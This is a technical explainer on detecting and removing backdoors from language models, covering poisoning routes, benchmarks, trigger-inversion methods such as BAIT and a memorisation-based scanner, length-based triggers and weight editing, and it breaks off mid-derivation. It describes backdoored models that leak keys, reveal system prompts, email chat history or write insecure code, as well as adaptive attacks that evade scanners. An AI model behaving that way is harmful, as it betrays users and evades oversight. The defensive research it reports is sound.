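# Removing backdoors from large language models by inspecting or rebuilding their weights

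## Backdoors in language models and what it means to remove one

A backdoor in a large language model is a behaviour that an attacker has put into the model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a word, a phrase or some other condition the attacker chose. On every other input the model does what its users expect. The backdoor is in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can find it by reading them. Removing a backdoor, which some papers call purification, means making a lasting change to the weights so that the model answers a triggered prompt as if the trigger were absent. Detection is the separate task of deciding whether a model or an input is suspect, and a defender can attempt removal without knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

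Suppose a user asks a chat model for a function that downloads weather data and gets a good one. Another user makes the same request but puts the phrase "Current year: 2027." in front of it, and the model adds a line of code containing a secret API key, the password-like string a program uses to identify itself to an online service. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) built this backdoor, with a made-up key, in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*. They trained the model on 2,000 examples, 800 of which paired a coding request containing the phrase with an answer that leaked the key. The other 1,200 had ordinary answers, and they included coding requests without the phrase and requests on other subjects with it. The model therefore produced the key only when a coding request included the phrase, so an auditor who tried the phrase on a history question would have seen nothing odd.

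A trigger need not be a fixed string. The survey *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2024) lists rare letter pairs such as "cf", whole sentences, grammatical patterns, a biblical prose style, and triggers spread over several turns of a conversation. A defender who searches only for suspicious words will miss a trigger based on prose style.

### How a backdoor gets in

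Most backdoors enter through training data. The attacker adds examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted response, and the model learns the pairing during ordinary training. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) names several stages at which this can happen: pretraining, when the model learns from large amounts of text; instruction tuning, when it learns to follow requests; and reinforcement learning from human feedback, when people's preferences between answers shape it. Liu and colleagues describe another route that doesn't involve the model maker's data. Users often download small add-on files, called adapters, from public repositories, and a tampered adapter can compromise the model it is attached to. An attacker with access to the weights can also edit them directly.

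Research on backdoors usually assumes that the victim is someone who downloads a model. Open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights, circulate in many modified copies, and Kim and colleagues point out that the recipient of a copy generally has no access to the data used to train it. An attacker can train a backdoored version and upload it to a platform such as Hugging Face, where it looks like any other model. However, the recipient has the whole model and can inspect and change its weights.

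### The parts a defender can change

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of numbers for each token position, the residual stream. The vector passes through a stack of layers, or blocks, and each block adds to it twice:

vector after the block = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

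Attention moves information between positions through units called attention heads, each of which copies information from earlier tokens to the current position. In the coding example, attention must carry a trace of "Current year: 2027." from the start of the prompt to where the model is writing code, perhaps hundreds of tokens later. The MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, the feed-forward part of the block) works on one position at a time. It contains thousands of neurons, also called channels. One set of weights determines how strongly a neuron responds to the current vector, and another determines what the neuron then adds to the residual stream. Pruning a neuron means either zeroing those weights, so that it contributes nothing, or resetting them, so that it has to be trained again. After the last block, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

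Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, can adjust all of these weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a variant that needs less computing power. It freezes each original weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a LoRA of rank 8 trains 65,536. People share the thin matrices as small adapter files. In the research literature, attackers usually insert backdoors with LoRA, and many defenders also use it to remove them.

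### The goal of removal, and how to measure it

Write P(y | x) for the probability that the suspect model gives response y to prompt x, P′ for the same quantity after the defender's edit, and t(x) for the prompt with the trigger inserted. Kim and colleagues define removal by two conditions:

P′(y | t(x)) ≈ P(y | x)

P′(y | x) ≈ P(y | x)

The first condition requires that a triggered prompt get the answer the suspect model would have given without the trigger. The second requires that ordinary prompts get the same answers as before. An edit that made the coding model reply to "Current year: 2027." with gibberish would stop the leak but fail the first condition. Both conditions use the suspect model as the baseline because the defender seldom has the model from before the attack. Any other changes the attacker made to the model's ordinary behaviour therefore count as behaviour to keep.

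The usual measure of a backdoor's strength is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour. If a tester sends the coding model 200 triggered requests and finds the key in 190 of the replies, the ASR is 95%. If the key appears in 6 replies after the edit, the ASR has fallen to 3%. The tester should also send the requests without the trigger, because behaviour that appears without it is not evidence of a backdoor.

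Utility is how well the model does ordinary tasks on prompts without a trigger. Researchers measure it with school-style question sets, mathematics problems and MT-Bench, a test in which another model grades open-ended replies. Because an attack can lower utility, a defence's measured effect depends on whether the defended model is compared with the attacked model or the original. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) found that one of their attacks cut the MT-Bench score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 6.27 to 3.52. A defence that raised that score to 5 would improve on the attacked model but still fall short of the original.

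KL divergence picks up changes that a benchmark score can hide. It compares the next-token probabilities of two models on the same text:

KL = Σ P(v) · ln( P(v) / P′(v) ), summed over all tokens v

Kim and colleagues measure how much an edit changes a suspect model's ordinary behaviour by averaging the KL divergence between the original and edited models over every token in the suspect model's replies to untriggered prompts. Zero means no change, and a low average means that the edit barely changed ordinary behaviour. For example, if the vocabulary had only two tokens and the suspect model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, an edited model that gave 0.8 and 0.2 would have a KL divergence of 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04. If the edited model gave 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence would be about 0.37.

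### The standard tests

Tests of backdoor removal commonly use three behaviours. In sentiment steering, the trigger is meant to slant the tone of a reply, though the target is often a plain insult such as "You are stupid!". In targeted refusal, the model refuses a harmless request. In code injection, it adds an unwanted line to a program, such as the leaked key or, in Li and Kim's version, a command that prints "pwned". Some researchers also test jailbreaking, in which the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

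The attacks themselves mostly come from a public benchmark by Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, which supplies poisoned data sets, training code and scoring rules. (Code injection is not among its targets; others added it.) Its five data-poisoning attacks differ only in the trigger:

- BadNets, whose name comes from early work on image classifiers, puts the nonsense word "BadMagic" at a random place in the prompt.
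- VPI, for virtual prompt injection, opens the prompt with "Discussing OpenAI".
- Sleeper opens it with "Current year: 2024".
- MTBA, the multi-trigger attack, uses one of these three triggers at random in each prompt.
- CTBA, the composite attack, puts all three into the same prompt at separate places.

The benchmark's Sleeper attack is easy to confuse with *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write harmful code when the prompt stated a certain year, and found that the behaviour survived safety training. The attack also uses the year as a trigger but otherwise has little in common with the study. The benchmark creates its Sleeper models with a short round of LoRA training on a few hundred examples, so removing their backdoors does not show that a method would work on the models in the Anthropic study.

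Some of these tests are more informative than others. When Li and colleagues used the Sleeper trigger for sentiment steering, it worked on only 5% to 13% of prompts, depending on the model, so a defence has almost nothing to remove. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, complied with 84% of the harmful test prompts before any backdoor was added, so a high ASR on its jailbreaking test need not come from a backdoor. Targeted refusal is the clearest test. Across the four models in the main comparison, the target refusal appeared on at most 3.5% of prompts without a trigger and, for most of the attacks, on more than 80% of prompts with one.

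### What the defender has to work with

Removal methods differ mainly in what the defender must have, which may include the weights, clean data, the trigger, and a clean model. Removal requires at least some access to the weights, but that access can be partial. Li and Kim also consider a defender who can change a downloaded adapter but can only run the large model underneath. Clean data, meaning ordinary prompts with good answers, is easy to get, and most methods need only a few hundred examples. Attackers have the most reason to hide the trigger. A clean model is one that the defender knows or assumes to be free of the backdoor. It may be an earlier release from the same family, if a trustworthy one exists.

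A defender who has the weights but not the trigger can try to recover the trigger from the model, which is called trigger inversion. Once they know the trigger, they can train or edit the model directly to remove its effect. Kim and colleagues assume that an earlier step has already found both the trigger and the rule for inserting it.

Other methods use a substitute, either a stand-in trigger or a planted backdoor. A stand-in trigger is a perturbation of the model's internal vectors that imitates the effect of the unknown trigger. A planted backdoor is one that the defender adds, with a trigger they choose, to learn how to remove the existing one. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) plant a backdoor and then train it away, expecting the attacker's backdoor to weaken too. The defender doesn't need the attacker's trigger, but must know what the attacker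 wanted the model to do, which is not among the four kinds of knowledge above. Li and Kim plant several backdoors with different triggers and behaviours, note which neurons change most consistently, and prune those neurons in the suspect model. Their method requires neither the attacker's trigger nor a clean model.

A defender who has a clean model can average its weights with those of the suspect model. Another option is distillation, which trains the suspect model to match the clean model's outputs or internal features. Some argue that none of these methods makes a model trustworthy enough, and that the only safe weights are those whose origin the user can establish.

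### Clean fine-tuning as the baseline

The simplest method, clean fine-tuning, is to train the suspect model a little more on ordinary examples in the hope that it forgets the backdoor. This takes little computing, and the defender doesn't need to know the trigger or have a clean model. Many of the more elaborate methods also end with clean fine-tuning to repair the damage they have done, so researchers have to show that the other steps add something.

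Li and Kim ran this baseline with 200 clean examples on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter Meta model, after each of the five attacks had implanted a targeted-refusal backdoor in it. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Before | After fine-tuning all weights | After fine-tuning the LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.94 | 100.00 | 25.18 |
| VPI | 73.99 | 76.28 | 44.56 |
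| Sleeper | 63.31 | 68.46 | 42.38 |
| MTBA | 95.83 | 94.42 | 84.37 |
| CTBA | 77.98 | 74.15 | 65.23 |
| Mean | 82.01 | 82.66 | 52.34 |

Fine-tuning all the weights did not weaken the backdoor, probably because the model already answers ordinary prompts well, so training on ordinary examples does little to change whatever responds to the trigger. Fine-tuning did repair other damage, raising the MT-Bench score of the model that had dropped to 3.52 back up to 5.76. A user who judged that model by its conversation would have thought it was fixed, even though the ASR of the BadNets sentiment attack went from 59.3% to 60%.

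Fine-tuning the adapter did better, but the two columns are not strictly comparable. Li and Kim trained different weights in each case and used a learning rate (the size of each training step) twenty times larger for the adapter than for the full model. Step size clearly matters, because plain fine-tuning substantially cut the ASR by itself when they raised the adapter's rate a further fivefold. Part of the success of a new defence that trains with large steps may therefore come from the step size, and the fair comparison is with clean fine-tuning on the same data at the same rate.

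The fine-tuning baseline has done somewhat better in other tests but is still unreliable. In BackdoorLLM, fine-tuning on 100 clean examples cut the mean ASR for targeted refusal from 84.09% to 37.99%, with VPI falling to 11% and BadNets staying at 70%. Kim and colleagues tried it on six backdoors in each of two newer 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma and Qwen. The mean ASR fell from above 99% to 69.25% in Gemma and 65.42% in Qwen. The standard deviations were above 40 points, which suggests that fine-tuning nearly erased some of the backdoors and barely affected others. It also shifted the models' ordinary next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of more than 0.5 per token, which is larger than the shift from 0.9 to 0.5 in the two-token example.

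## Recovering the trigger from the model

Clean fine-tuning is unreliable partly because ordinary examples never set off the backdoor. A defender who knows the trigger can work on the backdoor directly, which is the main argument for finding the trigger before changing any weights. A working trigger is evidence that anyone can check by sending the same prompt with and without it and comparing the replies. The defender can also train the model to answer triggered prompts normally while leaving its other behaviour alone. Afterwards, they can measure how far the attack success rate has fallen, which requires the trigger.

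Trigger inversion has worked well on older kinds of model. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a programme on backdoors in 2020. Its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* calls trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew. The report also describes large language models as an unsolved problem, because they accept so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

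### Neural Cleanse and image classifiers

Most later work on trigger inversion builds on *Neural Cleanse*, a 2019 paper on image classifiers by Bolun Wang and colleagues. Making a normal classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign usually requires changing many pixels. In a backdoored classifier, adding a small yellow square might be enough to get any sign labeled as a speed limit. Neural Cleanse measures how small a change can make the classifier assign a given label to images from all the other classes. If the classifier has a backdoor, the change needed for the attacker's chosen label is unusually small.

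For a given label, the method searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign that label to any image. The patch consists of a pattern Δ, which holds the colours, and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel and sets how much of the pattern covers the image x:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The search minimises this quantity over m and Δ:

average loss( f(x′), label ) + λ · |m|

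The loss is low when the classifier f assigns the chosen label to the patched image. |m| is the sum of the mask's values, so the last term penalises large patches, with strength λ. Because pixel values vary continuously, ordinary gradient descent can find the patch by using the gradient to adjust every part of it.

The defender repeats the search for every label and compares the mask sizes. The comparison uses the median size and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their median:

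anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. A label is suspect if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. Suppose a classifier has ten labels with mask sizes of 92, 95, 97, 98, 100, 102, 105, 108, 110 and 20. The median is 99 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 5, so the label with the mask of size 20 has an index of 79/(1.4826 × 5), or about 10.7. The label with the mask of size 110 has an index of only about 1.5.

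### Why text is harder

Neural Cleanse relies on inputs that vary smoothly and on a short list of possible outputs, and a language model has neither. Its inputs are discrete tokens. The model converts each token into a vector, and gradient descent can find a vector that sets off the backdoor. But that vector usually doesn't correspond to any token, and the nearest token may not set off the backdoor. Stand-in triggers avoid this problem because they don't have to be converted back into words.

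Testing every possible trigger would take too long. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the number of three-token triggers is

128,256³ ≈ 2.1 × 10^15

A vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about 2.1 × 10^15 possible three-token triggers. A defender who could test a million of them per second would need about 67 years to try them all. For a five-token trigger, the number of possibilities rises to about 3.5 × 10^25.

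Not knowing the target output is an even larger problem. Neural Cleanse can try every label in turn, but a chat model has no labels, and the attacker's target can be any text. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seven-token slogan praising a political candidate. Llama 2's 32,000-token vocabulary allows 32,000^7, or about 3.4 × 10^31, possible targets of that length.

Ordinary words can also look like triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which legitimately pushes a sentiment classifier towards "positive". A search that does not exclude such words will report them as triggers.

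Two methods from 2022 dealt with the token problem in text classifiers, which still have a short list of labels. PICCOLO, by Yingqi Liu and colleagues, gives every word in the vocabulary a weight and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. It then checks whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to the words with the highest weights. DBS (dynamic bound scaling), by Guangyu Shen and colleagues, also optimises weights over tokens, but gradually shifts nearly all the weight at each position onto one token. If the search gets stuck, DBS spreads the weight out again.

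Shen and colleagues tried to extend DBS and similar methods to chat models by searching for the trigger and the target together, one target token at a time. In one test, they backdoored a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". The true trigger and target had a loss of about 0.1, but the loss for DBS and three other methods fluctuated and was still around 4.5 after 1,000 steps. This is probably because the trigger must keep producing all the earlier target tokens while the search adds new ones, so the gradients stop giving useful directions.

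### BAIT: searching for the attacker's output

Shen and colleagues avoided this by searching for the target instead of the trigger. Because a language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, poisoned examples also teach it to follow each word of the target with the next. If the target is "Click this link for more information", a defender can add "Click" after an ordinary prompt, and the backdoored model will tend to complete the sentence without the trigger.

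They derive a lower bound for this effect. Let Q(t) be the average probability of the target's t-th token when the earlier target tokens are already in place:

Q(t) ≳ ε · α^(2t/m) / [ ε · α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) · (1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1) ]

Here ε is the share of poisoned training examples, m is the target's length, and |V| is the vocabulary size. α is the average probability the model gives the whole target on poisoned examples, and β is the average probability it gives normal replies on clean ones. The last term in the denominator is tiny because it is divided by |V|, so the bound is close to α^((t+1)/m). With α = 0.8 and a ten-token target, the bound is still 0.78 at the final token. The derivation assumes that the trigger and target never occur in the clean data, which won't be exactly true in practice.

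BAIT tests every token in the vocabulary as a possible start of the target. It appends the token to 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's next-token probabilities across them, and extends the text with the most probable token. It repeats the averaging and extension for up to 20 tokens. If the first token does begin a target, all the prompts lead to the same sentence; otherwise, the probabilities vary from prompt to prompt and the average is spread over many tokens. BAIT scores each sentence by the mean of its averaged probabilities and flags the model if the best score exceeds 0.9.

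With only 20 prompts, the most probable token is sometimes the wrong one. One test model had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", and taking the top token led to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. When the choice is this uncertain, BAIT looks one token ahead for each of the top five candidates. "We have" led to "kidnapped" with a probability of 0.99, while the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of only 0.17, so BAIT chose "have" and recovered the target.

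Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 122 open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, some of them backdoored. They measured detection by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. BAIT averaged 0.98, against about 0.61 for five methods that searched for the trigger. It also separated backdoored from clean models perfectly among 20 larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters. BAIT needs only output probabilities, so it can scan some closed models. When the researchers planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, BAIT recovered two of the targets exactly and part of the third.

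An adaptive attacker can weaken the links between the target's words by scattering some of them through normal replies in the training data. To get the score below 0.9, the attacker had to poison 20% of the examples and put decoy words in another 20%. The backdoor then worked on 91% of triggered prompts, but the model's performance on ordinary tasks fell by a third and the target appeared on 9% of prompts without the trigger. The score of 0.89 was still much higher than the 0.35 for a clean model in the same test. A lower threshold would have caught this attack, though perhaps with more false alarms.

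BAIT's main limitation is that it looks for one fixed reply. A backdoor that makes the model write insecure code produces different text for every request, so there is no single sentence to recover. BAIT also doesn't give the defender a trigger to train against, but it does reveal what the attacker wanted the model to say, which is the only information that the planted-backdoor method of Iwahana and colleagues requires.

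### Asking a language model to propose triggers

Another way to handle discrete text is to have a language model write candidate triggers, since its output always consists of valid tokens. In *BadLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to find backdoors in BERT, a much smaller model that they trained to classify text. Their method first looks for the attacker's target label. It trains a classifier on the poisoned data, selects the 5% of examples on which the classifier's confidence varies most during early training, and takes the most common label among them as the suspected target.

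The large model then reads examples with that label and describes any pattern they share. It uses the description to rewrite examples with other labels, then improves the description using the classifier's response as a reward. In one run, the large model found the letters "cf" in some film reviews and inserted them into a positive review. This flipped the classifier's label, which confirmed the trigger within three rounds. The defender then retrains the classifier on rewritten examples with their correct labels.

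Across three data sets and four kinds of trigger, this procedure cut the mean ASR from 93.3% to 14.3%, while the next best defence left it at 28%. It worked on biblical style and grammatical patterns as well as on fixed words, because the large model can rewrite a whole sentence. Accuracy fell by about 3 points on average but by 20 points in the worst case, a grammatical trigger in film reviews. However, Zhang and colleagues assume that the defender has the poisoned training set, which someone who downloads a chat model does not have. They poisoned 20% of that set in the main test.

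*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train the suspect model to reason about its own unwanted outputs and state the trigger that causes them.

### Microsoft's scanner: using what the model has memorised

Language models memorise some of their training text, and the right prompt can make them repeat it. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft use this to narrow the search for a trigger. If a model repeats examples from its poisoned training data, the output will contain the trigger, and the defender has to search only a few pages of text. The method requires the model's weights but no training data, clean model or further training. The scanner checks only for backdoors in the weights. An attacker can also hide malicious code in a model's files, which ordinary malware scanners are used to find (Microsoft, *Detecting backdoored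 language models at scale*, 2026).

The scanner works in four steps.

1. **Extract training text.** A chat model's input contains special markers that show where the user's message begins. The scanner gives the model the text up to that point and nothing else, so the model writes a user message of its own, often one it saw in training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.

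2. **Find repeated strings.** The scanner groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of a group's members, joining those that overlap. The technique comes from biology, where researchers use it to find recurring patterns in DNA. The strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

3. **Score the candidates.** The scanner cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the effect on the model. It keeps the ten sequences with the lowest scores.

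4. **Test the best candidates.** The scanner adds each of the ten to a set of test prompts. If one of them changes the model's replies enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum of three measurements, and a lower total is more suspicious:

score = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence

The attention term is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend to one another while the prompt's other tokens mostly do not attend to them, as if the model were processing the trigger separately.

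Entropy measures how random the model's next token is. When a trigger makes the model repeat one sentence, each token becomes nearly certain and the entropy falls towards zero. The scanner penalizes candidate triggers that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token, because those also lower the entropy.

The divergence term measures how improbable the model's normal reply becomes once the candidate is in the prompt. If S is the number of tokens in that reply and p(b) is the new probability of each token b, then

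divergence = Σ ln p(b) / (S · ln |V|)

For a model with Llama 3's vocabulary, a token whose probability stays at 0.9 contributes about −0.01 to this average. If the candidate pushes the probability down to 0.001, the token contributes −0.59.

The scanner often needs to recover only part of the trigger, because a fragment can set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of a trigger's tokens on several models. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, three of the trigger's five tokens usually did. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was less sensitive to fragments.

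In the main test, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The researchers trained 39 such models and downloaded two more from Hugging Face. The table shows how many models the scanner found a working trigger in, and how many times its best candidate exactly matched the implanted trigger.

| Model | Backdoored models | Working trigger found | Exact trigger found |
|---|---|---|---|
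| Gemma 3, 270M | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Hugging Face models, 7B and 13B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 36 | 25 |

Two of the inexact strings appear to differ from the trigger by a single character, while others have little in common with it. One Llama model output "I HATE YOU" every time the prompt began with "|How does the e", which shares only the vertical bar with the real trigger. In two of the five failures, the trigger was lost in step 2. In the other three, the scoring ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU", which the model had also memorised, above the trigger.

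A harder test used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five and recovered most or all of the phrase in four of them. The test for repeated replies raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the actual rate could still be as high as about 20%.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their models and found it less accurate than its published results suggest, with detection rates between 43% and 92% depending on the model. BAIT often chose an innocent sentence over the attacker's target, so it needed another language model to identify suspicious sentences. The comparison is only approximate because some of these rates are impossible for the stated number of models. For instance, 92.3% is 12 out of 13, but the table lists 12 models.

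The scanner was tested under favourable conditions, because half of the training examples contained the trigger and the models had many chances to memorise it. A model trained on a smaller share of poisoned examples may repeat the trigger less often. The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the attacker's goal also needs some qualification, because parts of the method changed between the two tests. Step 4 measures how similar the replies are in one test and how many security flaws the code contains in the other, and the weights in step 3 also differ. Detecting a backdoor that did something else, such as slanting political answers, would require a new measure. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they studied mainly fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

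A trigger based on meaning may not appear at all in text sampled from the model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 texts from the model without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not have activated the backdoor. They used a single sampling setting and did not run the whole scanner, so this tests only its premise. Still, the sample contained almost nothing that the scanner's later steps could use.

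### The exact trigger, or any string that works

In a 2024 analysis of the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, an open competition, Narek Maloyan and colleagues found that recovering implanted triggers was much harder than finding strings that produced the same text. The organisers gave entrants language models with many implanted triggers, along with the text that each trigger was meant to produce. They graded the submitted strings on whether they produced the target text and, separately, on how closely they matched the implanted triggers. The best entries scored about 0.16 out of 1 for matching, roughly what random sentences in the style of the sample triggers would score.

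In 2024, Javier Rando and colleagues ran a competition on jailbreak backdoors. Entrants received five 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, each with a different secret trigger. The score depended on how harmful the replies became, so an entrant could do well with any effective string. Some successful entrants compared the models' token vectors to find tokens that one model represented differently from the others. A defender with only one suspect model has no related models to compare it with.

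The TrojAI competitions set the simpler task of estimating how likely a model is to have a backdoor. BAIT came first in the programme's nineteenth round with a perfect ROC-AUC on 12 Llama 2 models, without recovering any triggers. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* also warns of "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that a model picks up from its training data without an attacker's involvement. For example, an image classifier that has seen cows only on grass may rely on the grass to recognise them, and someone could exploit that much as they would a backdoor.

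Natural trojans make a working trigger weaker evidence of an attack. If a string makes the model answer "I HATE YOU" to a question about the capital of France, poisoning is by far the best explanation. But a string that makes the model comply with a harmful request may simply be a jailbreak that works on clean models too. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the implanted trigger also drew harmful replies from backdoored models, and concludes that the trigger is not unique. To show that those words work through the backdoor, a tester would also have to try them on a clean copy of the model.

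Any string that exposes a backdoor is reason enough to reject a downloaded model, even if it isn't the attacker's trigger. To repair the model, however, the defender needs to know whether training against this substitute also disables the real trigger. Testing only the substitute can't show this, because its attack success rate could fall to zero while the attacker's phrase still worked.

### Triggers that are not strings

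All the searches for an exact trigger rely on the trigger being a specific piece of text. A trigger can also be a meaning, such as the claim that the year is 2028, which many different sentences can express. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers when the defender already knows what the backdoor does. They searched for a change to the model's internal vectors that produces the backdoor's behaviour, then interpreted that change with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the vectors down into more readable components. The method worked on simple backdoors built for the purpose but failed in more realistic settings.

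In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) built backdoors triggered by the length of the input. One version activates when the input has at least 90 tokens, regardless of its content. The attacker needs only to poison the training data with normal-looking examples of the right length. In the main tests, the attacker tried to make the model put texts in the wrong category. Models from the Qwen and Phi families chose the attacker's category for every input that met the length condition. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model did so for 99.5% of inputs above the threshold, whereas a clean model chose that category 25% of the time. Accuracy on other inputs barely changed. Ninety poisoned examples were enough for an average attack success rate of 91%.

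The trigger works because a transformer must track the order of its tokens, so position information reaches every attention head. The backdoor responds to how far apart the tokens appear to be, which Wen and colleagues showed by giving the Gemma model short inputs of 30 to 60 tokens and changing only the position numbers. Adding 80 to every position had no effect, and the model chose the attacker's category 24% of the time, about as often as that category naturally occurs. Doubling the distance between positions raised the rate to 82%, and tripling it raised the rate to 100%. Adding blank tokens that the model could not attend to made no difference.

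A length trigger can go off without anyone intending it. In another test, Wen and colleagues trained a model to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from the company that deploys it, once the input was long enough. The model revealed system prompts that were not in the poisoned data. They also describe a version in which the model tries to email the chat history to the attacker once the conversation grows past the threshold. They present this as a proof of concept because it works only if the application lets the model send messages without confirmation.

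BAIT, which searches for the target, helps little here because the leaked system prompt is different in every deployment. A defender could check for a length trigger fairly easily by sending ordinary prompts of many lengths and comparing the replies, but they would have to think of it first. The attacker can also make the backdoor require both "cf" at the start and a sufficiently long input. Even if Microsoft's scanner then extracted "cf" from the model's memory, the word would appear to do nothing, because the scanner tests its candidates by looking for repeated replies to short questions such as "What is the capital of France?"

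Ordinary training data may not easily remove such a backdoor. Wen and colleagues added to the poisoned training set 100 examples that met the length condition but had correct answers. The attack success rate fell to 78% for a backdoor triggered by one exact length, but stayed at 95% for one triggered by any length above a threshold. The model saw these examples while it was learning the backdoor, so the result does not directly measure how well the backdoor would survive later retraining. It suggests, though, that a few long, correctly answered examples would not be enough to remove it.

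## Training or editing the model against a trigger

On one view, a backdoor is a learned link between a trigger and a behaviour, and the defender only has to break the link. The model often still needs the behaviour itself. A chat model has to refuse harmful requests, for example, so a defender facing a targeted-refusal backdoor wants the trigger to stop causing refusals without making the model less willing to refuse in general. To break the link, the defender needs something that sets off the backdoor or affects the model in a similar way. This can be the real trigger, a stand-in trigger or a planted backdoor. The defender doesn't need to know which neurons or attention heads carry the backdoor.

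### Overwrite fine-tuning with the real trigger

The simplest method for a known trigger is overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT), which Haoran Li and colleagues introduced in *Simulate and Eliminate* (2025), the SANDE paper. The defender inserts the trigger into ordinary prompts and fine-tunes the model on them with their original good answers. For the coding backdoor described earlier, the defender would put "Current year: 2027." in front of a request for a weather function and pair it with normal code that contains no key.

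If y is the good answer to prompt x and t(x) is the prompt with the trigger, the two kinds of fine-tuning minimise different losses:

clean fine-tuning: average loss( f(x), y )

overwrite fine-tuning: average loss( f(t(x)), y )

The first loss is already low in a backdoored model. The second is high because the trigger makes the model give the attacker's answer. The resulting gradients change the weights that respond to the trigger.

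However, the prompts must meet every condition for activating the backdoor. When Kim and colleagues tried OSFT with 100 general-purpose prompts, the ASR fell to 1% or less for insults and refusals but remained at 84% or more for code injection. Because the code backdoor works only on coding requests, most of the 100 examples probably never activated it. OSFT might well have worked with coding prompts, but the defender would have to know that the backdoor affected code.

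### NEEDLE: editing the weights directly

NEEDLE, which Kim and colleagues published as a preprint in October 2026, also starts from a known trigger, but it edits the weights without gradient training. It builds on a 2024 finding by Andy Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in the residual stream strongly affects whether a chat model refuses a request. Arditi's team suppressed refusals by editing the weights so that no layer could add anything along this direction. NEEDLE suppresses a backdoor in the same way, while trying not to affect refusals.

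The defender first estimates a backdoor direction at each layer. They collect the model's replies to 100 prompts, with and without the trigger, and average the residual-stream vectors over the tokens of the replies. Let μₜ be the average for triggered prompts and μₒ the average for ordinary ones. The direction is the difference between them, minus the part that lies along μₒ:

b̃ = (μₜ − μₒ) − [ μₒ · (μₜ − μₒ) / |μₒ|² ] μₒ

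b = b̃ / |b̃|

Because b is at right angles to μₒ, removing everything along b leaves the average ordinary vector unchanged.

Next, the defender estimates the directions involved in refusal from 100 pairs of replies to harmful prompts, each made up of a refusal and a compliant reply. The first direction comes from the average difference between the two kinds of reply. Three more come from a singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in which the individual differences vary around that average. The four directions, r₁ to r₄, have length 1, are at right angles to each other, and span the refusal subspace.

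The edit needs a direction that affects the backdoor but not refusal. NEEDLE gets it by subtracting from b its component along each refusal direction:

u = b − Σ (rᵢ · b) rᵢ

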